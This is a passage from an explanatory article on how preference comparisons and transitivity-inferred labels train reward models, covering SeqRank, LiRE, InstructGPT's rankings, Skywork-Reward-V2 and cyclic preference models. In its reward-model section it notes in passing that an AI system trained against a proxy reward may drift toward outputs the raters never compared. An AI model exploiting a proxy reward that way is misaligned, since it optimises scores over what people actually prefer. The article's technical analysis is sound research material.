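| Random checks | 6 | Direct answers for six of the inferred cells, and a 98% chance that a coin-tosser contradicts at least one |
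| Repeats | 5 | A rough idea of how stable the answers are, and a 97% chance that a coin-tosser reverses at least one |

If the sort finishes early, the remaining questions can go to checks.

This division can detect a rater who guesses, but not much else. At 95% confidence, even if all six checks agree with the table, as many as three of the five unchecked cells could still contradict the rater's direct answers. Five repeats without a reversal are consistent with a reversal rate of up to 45%. For one rater and eight items, asking about every pair is probably a better use of the 28 questions, because it leaves nothing to infer and lets the researcher count circular triads. Without repeats, however, the researcher can't tell whether a cycle would recur.

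Dividing the budget makes more sense with many raters or longer lists. Twenty people with 28 questions each would provide 120 checks and 100 repeats, enough to estimate the average rates, though a few careless raters could still go unnoticed. For fifty items, merge sort takes at most 237 questions, so a budget of 500 leaves at least 263. The researcher could use 150 of those for checks and 113 for repeats. If all 150 checks agreed with the table, they would put an upper bound of 2% on the contradiction rate.

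## Training reward models on inferred preferences

Researchers who train an AI system on human preferences usually want a reward model rather than a finished comparison table. A reward model is a program that scores any output, including outputs no rater has seen. To train it, researchers give it pairs of outputs with the raters' answers and adjust it until the preferred output in each pair tends to score higher. This amounts to fitting a Bradley-Terry model in which a neural network computes the scores. The AI system then learns to produce outputs that score well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, stresses that the reward model is only a proxy. Its scores for outputs unlike any the raters compared are guesses, and the AI system may end up producing such outputs.

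Limited rater time restricts how much the reward model can learn. One experiment described below taught a simulated humanoid to walk using 40,000 answers from a program that knew the true reward. A person taking ten seconds per answer would have needed 111 hours. Transitivity provides extra training pairs without taking more of the raters' time. Here, a label is any pair with a known winner, whether it came from a rater or from an inference.

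### SeqRank: comparing each clip with the latest or the best

In *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2023) proposed SeqRank, a method for training robots. In the usual approach, the rater compares two random clips of the robot's movement, then two new ones, so no answers form a chain. With SeqRank, the rater compares each new clip with one they have already seen, which is either the latest clip or the best so far, depending on which of two rules is used.

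Hwang and colleagues give an example of ten clips with true rewards, in order, of 2, 5, 1, 8, 6, 4, 3, 7, 9 and 10. Under the latest-clip rule, answers form a chain only while the rewards keep rising or keep falling. The last four clips (3, 7, 9, 10) rise steadily, so three answers produce six labels. Under the best-so-far rule, a new clip that loses adds only one label, but a clip that wins is also taken to beat everything the old best had beaten. When the last clip beats the 9, that one answer produces nine labels.

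| Method | Answers | Labels in the example | Average for ten clips in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest clip | 9 | 15 | 12 |
| Best clip so far | 9 | 26 | 14 |

Under the best-so-far rule, the nth clip is the best so far with probability 1/n, in which case it adds n − 1 labels. Otherwise it adds one. The average is therefore 2(n − 1)/n labels, which adds up to about 16 labels from ten answers for the second through eleventh clips. Over a long sequence, the yield approaches two labels per answer.

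For the latest-clip rule, Hwang and colleagues give a long-run yield of 1.392. The exact figure seems to be slightly higher. A stretch of k clips rises or falls steadily with probability 2/k!, and adding these probabilities for k = 2, 3, 4 and so on gives 1.437. (For four clips, the average over all 24 orders is 3.75 labels, while their formula gives 3.72.)

The analysis assumes a rater who always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. Under the best-so-far rule, wrongly preferring a new clip adds more wrong labels on average than wrongly rejecting one. Suppose the rater has seen nine clips and the current best really is the best of them. If she wrongly prefers the tenth, the method adds nine labels, of which five are wrong on average. If she wrongly rejects a tenth clip that is truly the best, the method adds one wrong label. With a constant error rate of 20%, the method would look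 more productive because the tenth clip would add 3.1 labels on average instead of 1.8, but 30% of those labels would be wrong.

### What SeqRank gained

In simulation, Hwang and colleagues compared both rules with random pairs, giving each method the same number of answers:

| | Latest clip | Best clip so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in five locomotion tasks | +10.3% | +29.0% |
| Success rate in six manipulation tasks | +1.2% | +25.0% |

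The 25.0% is a relative gain, from an average success rate of 65.7% to 82.1%. The 29.0% is the increase in total reward across all five tasks, and nearly two thirds of that increase came from a four-legged robot whose reward roughly doubled, from 353.5 to 728.8. Reward rose 5% for a simulated walker and 7% for a running cheetah.

These results don't show that the inferred labels caused the improvement. The latest-clip rule supplied about 40% more labels than random pairs and barely helped with manipulation. The best-so-far rule supplied even more, but it also included the best available clip in every question. That may teach the reward model more about good movements, which are the ones the robot has to learn.

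Hwang and colleagues also ran trials with 35 people, using the cheetah. Five trained a robot from scratch with 200 answers, and the best-so-far rule did 47.7% better than random pairs, while the latest-clip rule did 38.6% better. The other 30 gave only 20 answers to fine-tune models that had already learned from simulated answers. Participants rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5 for the best-so-far rule, 3.00 for the latest-clip rule and 2.20 for random pairs, and said it was convenient to compare each clip with their favourite. This convenience could improve their answers, but that benefit would come from the choice of pairs, not from transitivity.

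### LiRE: ranked lists with ties

LiRE, a 2024 method from Choi and colleagues, inserts each new clip into a sorted list, which yields far more preference labels per answer. By default, it starts a new list after 100 answers, when the current list holds about 47 clips, which form roughly 1,100 pairs.

The rater can also call two clips equal, and the new clip then joins the other clip's group. LiRE treats all clips in a group as tied, which assumes that ties are transitive. The simulated rater breaks this assumption, as the coffee drinker did, because it reports a tie whenever two rewards differ by less than a threshold (12.5 in the main tests). LiRE did better with a lower threshold. With a threshold of 25, it did about as well as independent pairs on one task, pressing a button from above. Wrongly inferred ties may be part of the reason, but a rater who reports more ties also gives less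 information.

In their test with randomly reversed answers, Choi and colleagues also converted up to 30% of ties into preferences. On a lever-pulling task, LiRE with 30% wrong answers beat independent pairs with no wrong answers.

This robustness may arise partly because several answers determine each clip's place. Inserting a clip into a correct list of 15 takes four questions. If each answer has a 20% chance of error and the clip is equally likely to belong anywhere, about 13% of the 15 resulting labels are wrong on average, compared with 20% for independent pairs. The advantage shrinks as mistakes accumulate in the list.

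Some of LiRE's success has nothing to do with lists. Choi and colleagues also changed how the reward model turns scores into probabilities. In the usual version, the odds of A over B are e^(u_A − u_B), and the robot learns to maximise u. In theirs, the odds are simply one score divided by the other, so the robot in effect maximises e^u, which exaggerates the differences between the best clips. They tested the two changes separately, with 500 answers each time:

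| Training | Closing a box | Turning a dial | Pulling a lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs, usual scores | 10.3% | 50.2% | 50.5% |
| Lists, usual scores | 22.7% | 65.9% | 57.9% |
| Independent pairs, new scores | 11.3% | 77.3% | 70.2% |
| Lists, new scores | 51.5% | 79.1% | 95.7% |

The figures are success rates. On the dial and the lever, changing the scores alone helped more than changing to lists alone.

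When both methods used the new scores, LiRE averaged 74.8% across the manipulation tasks and SeqRank averaged 61.8%. LiRE used fewer than half as many different clips, so more varied clips can't explain its lead. But Choi and colleagues list SeqRank's yield as 1.392, so this seems to have been its weaker version.

The human evidence for LiRE comes from one of its authors, who gave 200 answers for each method on the button task. With the new scores, the success rates were 43.3% for independent pairs, 74.1% for SeqRank and 90.7% for LiRE.

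### What an inferred label can teach a reward model

An inferred label contains no new information about the rater. If a reward model already scores A above B and B above C, it must also score A above C, so adding the inferred label that A is preferred to C can't correct its ranking.

Inferred labels can still change what the model learns, because researchers don't train it until it fits every answer perfectly. Suppose all eight items from A to H start with equal scores, and the rater answers the seven neighbour questions correctly. In the first training step, each label raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount. B through G each have one win and one loss, so their changes cancel and only A and H move. If transitivity supplies the other 21 labels, the net changes from A to H are 7, 5, 3, 1, −1, −3, −5 and −7 times that amount, so the scores are in the right order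 from the first step.

Choi and colleagues credit their results to something similar. They argue that labels putting C above B, B above A and C above A show that C beats A by more than it beats B. This is true of any scores that fit the labels. But the size of the gap between two clips then depends on how many other clips lie between them, and so on which clips the researcher included. If seven nearly identical clips lie between two others, the scores of those two will end up far apart.

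Four training runs would show where the gains come from:

| Run | Pairs asked | Labels used for training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random pairs | The answers |
| Chosen | The pairs that the method picks | The answers |
| Repeated | The same chosen pairs | The answers, copied until they match the number of labels in the inferred run |
| Inferred | The same chosen pairs | The answers and everything that follows from them |

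If the chosen run beats the random run, the choice of pairs helps. If the repeated run beats the chosen run, the model benefits from more training on the same answers. The inferences themselves would account only for any lead the inferred run has over the repeated run.

The main experiments on SeqRank and LiRE compare only the random and inferred runs. Choi and colleagues come closer to separating the explanations by varying the length of the lists while keeping the total at 500 answers. The success rate at pulling a lever rose from 70.2% with one answer per list to 99.3% with all 500 in a single list, but longer lists change the pairs as well as adding labels. Choi and colleagues also report that LiRE with 200 answers beat independent pairs with 1,000. LiRE still had more labels, about 2,200 against 1,000, so this result doesn't separate the explanations either, but it does show that lists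 can save raters a lot of work.

### Ranking several responses at once

Researchers can also get many pairs by asking one person for a ranking. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and OpenAI used every pair from each ranking. Four responses make six pairs and nine make 36, so the 33,000 prompts would have produced about 200,000 to 1.2 million labels.

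The saving in effort is smaller than these numbers suggest. Ranking nine responses by comparing two at a time takes at least 19 comparisons in the worst case, so 36 labels amount to fewer than two per comparison. Rankings also can't contain cycles, so if a contractor would have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A when asked about each pair separately, the ranking won't show it.

At first, OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass. It learned the particular responses instead of what made them better. With nine responses to a prompt, each appears in eight pairs, so the model trained on it eight times in one pass. OpenAI then kept all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged them into a single update. This stopped the overfitting, and the model predicted preferences on unseen data much better. It also had to process each response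 only once per pass.

The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that averaging stops prompts with many responses from dominating. Without it, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four. The same precaution would suit labels inferred by transitivity, whose errors are also correlated. It would limit the influence of a long list built on a few answers, though it would not correct a wrong label.

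InstructGPT kept the same labels and changed only how the reward model trained on them, so the improvement did not come from better pairs or more labels. A further run could have trained only on pairs of neighbouring responses in each ranking. Because those pairs imply all the others by transitivity, this run would have shown whether the remaining labels add anything.

Later work followed the same approach. According to *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025), a method called ALMoST trained on every pair from a ranking, and another project split the preference equally between tied responses.

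Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, report that earlier theoretical guarantees failed to improve when raters ranked more options, and sometimes got worse. They assume the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. The rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to e^u, where u is the option's score, then picks a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. For a fixed number of questions, their upper bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of options in each question, so the bound for eight options is half the bound for two. This comparison doesn't account for the rater's time, and ranking eight options takes longer than choosing between two. Plackett-Luce also gives every option a single score, so the result doesn't cover preferences that cycle.

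### Pooling raters who disagree

A reward model usually learns from many people, whose pooled preferences can cycle, as Kim, Max and Sue's did. Zeng and colleagues give the same kind of example with three language model responses, and a reward model would score all three equally.

This is a constructed case, and it is less clear how often it happens with real raters. One indication is that 10% of inferred comparisons contradicted the crowd workers' direct votes on search results, though some of those contradictions were probably errors. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. The remaining disagreement could reflect many differences in taste, but we can't tell from the agreement rate how many cycles those differences produce.

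*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes a proof that pairwise answers from a mixed group can't identify the types of rater in it, but rankings of three or more responses can, because a ranking shows which preferences occur together in one person. A project that wants to use SeqRank or LiRE with many raters should build a separate list for each rater, so that no label combines answers from different people.

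Some researchers look for a system that wins at least half its comparisons against any other system, instead of using scores. In Zeng and colleagues' example, this system would give each of the three responses a third of the time. They note that this approach requires a model that predicts the preference for each pair directly.

### Skywork-Reward-V2: discarding what doesn't fit

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked on the quality of existing labels instead of inferring new ones. They gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its label disagreed with a reward model, whether or not the pair was part of a cycle.

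The work had two stages:

1. People checked a small set of pairs, using search engines and other tools. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model, found the checked pairs that it got wrong, and searched the collection for up to eight similar pairs for each mistake. Language models relabelled those, with human-checked examples to guide them. This ran for eight rounds.
2. Across the remaining millions of pairs, the best reward model accepted the labels it agreed with, and language models judged the others. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, provided another test.

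The result suggests that more labels don't always help. In an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs didn't improve on the initial model. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, the gain was 0.4 points when people saw only the conversation and the two responses, and 3.2 points when they could also use the full guidelines and tools.

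Liu and colleagues took discarded pairs labeled with the wrong winner and reversed them. Adding the corrected pairs to the training data of their largest model raised its average score over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. This suggests that a wrong inferred label could also harm a model, not just fail to improve it, though they tested no inferred labels.

The filter can't distinguish a labeling mistake from a real cycle in preferences. If a reward model gives each response a single score, its scores must contradict at least one label in any cycle, so the filter always marks one as suspect. If the cycle is real, dropping or reversing that label makes the data more consistent but less accurate.

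### Scores with a cyclic part

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, keep the cycles and give them a separate part of the model. The log-odds of response i over response j are

(r_i − r_j) + c_ij

Here r is an ordinary score and c is a cyclic term. In the simplest version, c comes from two extra numbers for each response, combined as in Lee and Chen's model of StarCraft players. Each pair of numbers has a fixed length as a vector, so c is bounded for any given prompt, and a large enough difference in r always outweighs it.

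An earlier design, the General Preference Model, has only the cyclic term. With two numbers per response, it can't represent a cycle of three responses together with a fourth that beats them all. Each response is then a point on a circle and beats the responses in the half-circle on one side of it. Three responses that form a cycle must be spread around the whole circle, so the fourth response's half-circle can't contain all three.

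Huang and colleagues tested this arrangement on artificial data. The new model learned which response beat all the others sooner than the earlier design with four numbers, and its final accuracy was higher. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which the model has to pick out the right responses, the differences were small:

| Base model | Ordinary scores | Best cyclic-only model | Scores with a cyclic part |
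|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

All the models in each row trained on the same pairs, so neither the choice of pairs nor the number of labels explains the gain. But the gain needn't come from cyclic preferences. Answers in RewardBench 2 are right or wrong, so a model can do better on it even if human preferences don't cycle. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that the cyclic term may have learned part of the ordinary ranking. The term is purely cyclic only if its numbers average zero across responses, and in one trained model the averages were 0.13 and −0.51.

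The gains are also about as large as the effects of minor design changes. For Llama, no longer fixing the length of the number pairs lowered the average by 0.97 points in one version and raised it by 0.58 in another. Huang and colleagues emphasise the questions with several equally good answers, where the new model was correct on 76 of 102 (74.51%), compared with 75 (73.53%) for ordinary scores.

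In a more direct test, people would compare all three pairs in many sets of three responses, and answer each question more than once to distinguish consistent cycles from mistakes. Researchers could then train both kinds of model on some of the sets and see which better predicts the answers in the rest. If the model with a cyclic part predicted recurring cycles in the remaining sets, it would show that ordinary scores miss real cycles in people's preferences, and that labels inferred by transitivity would sometimes train a reward model to favor the response people like less.
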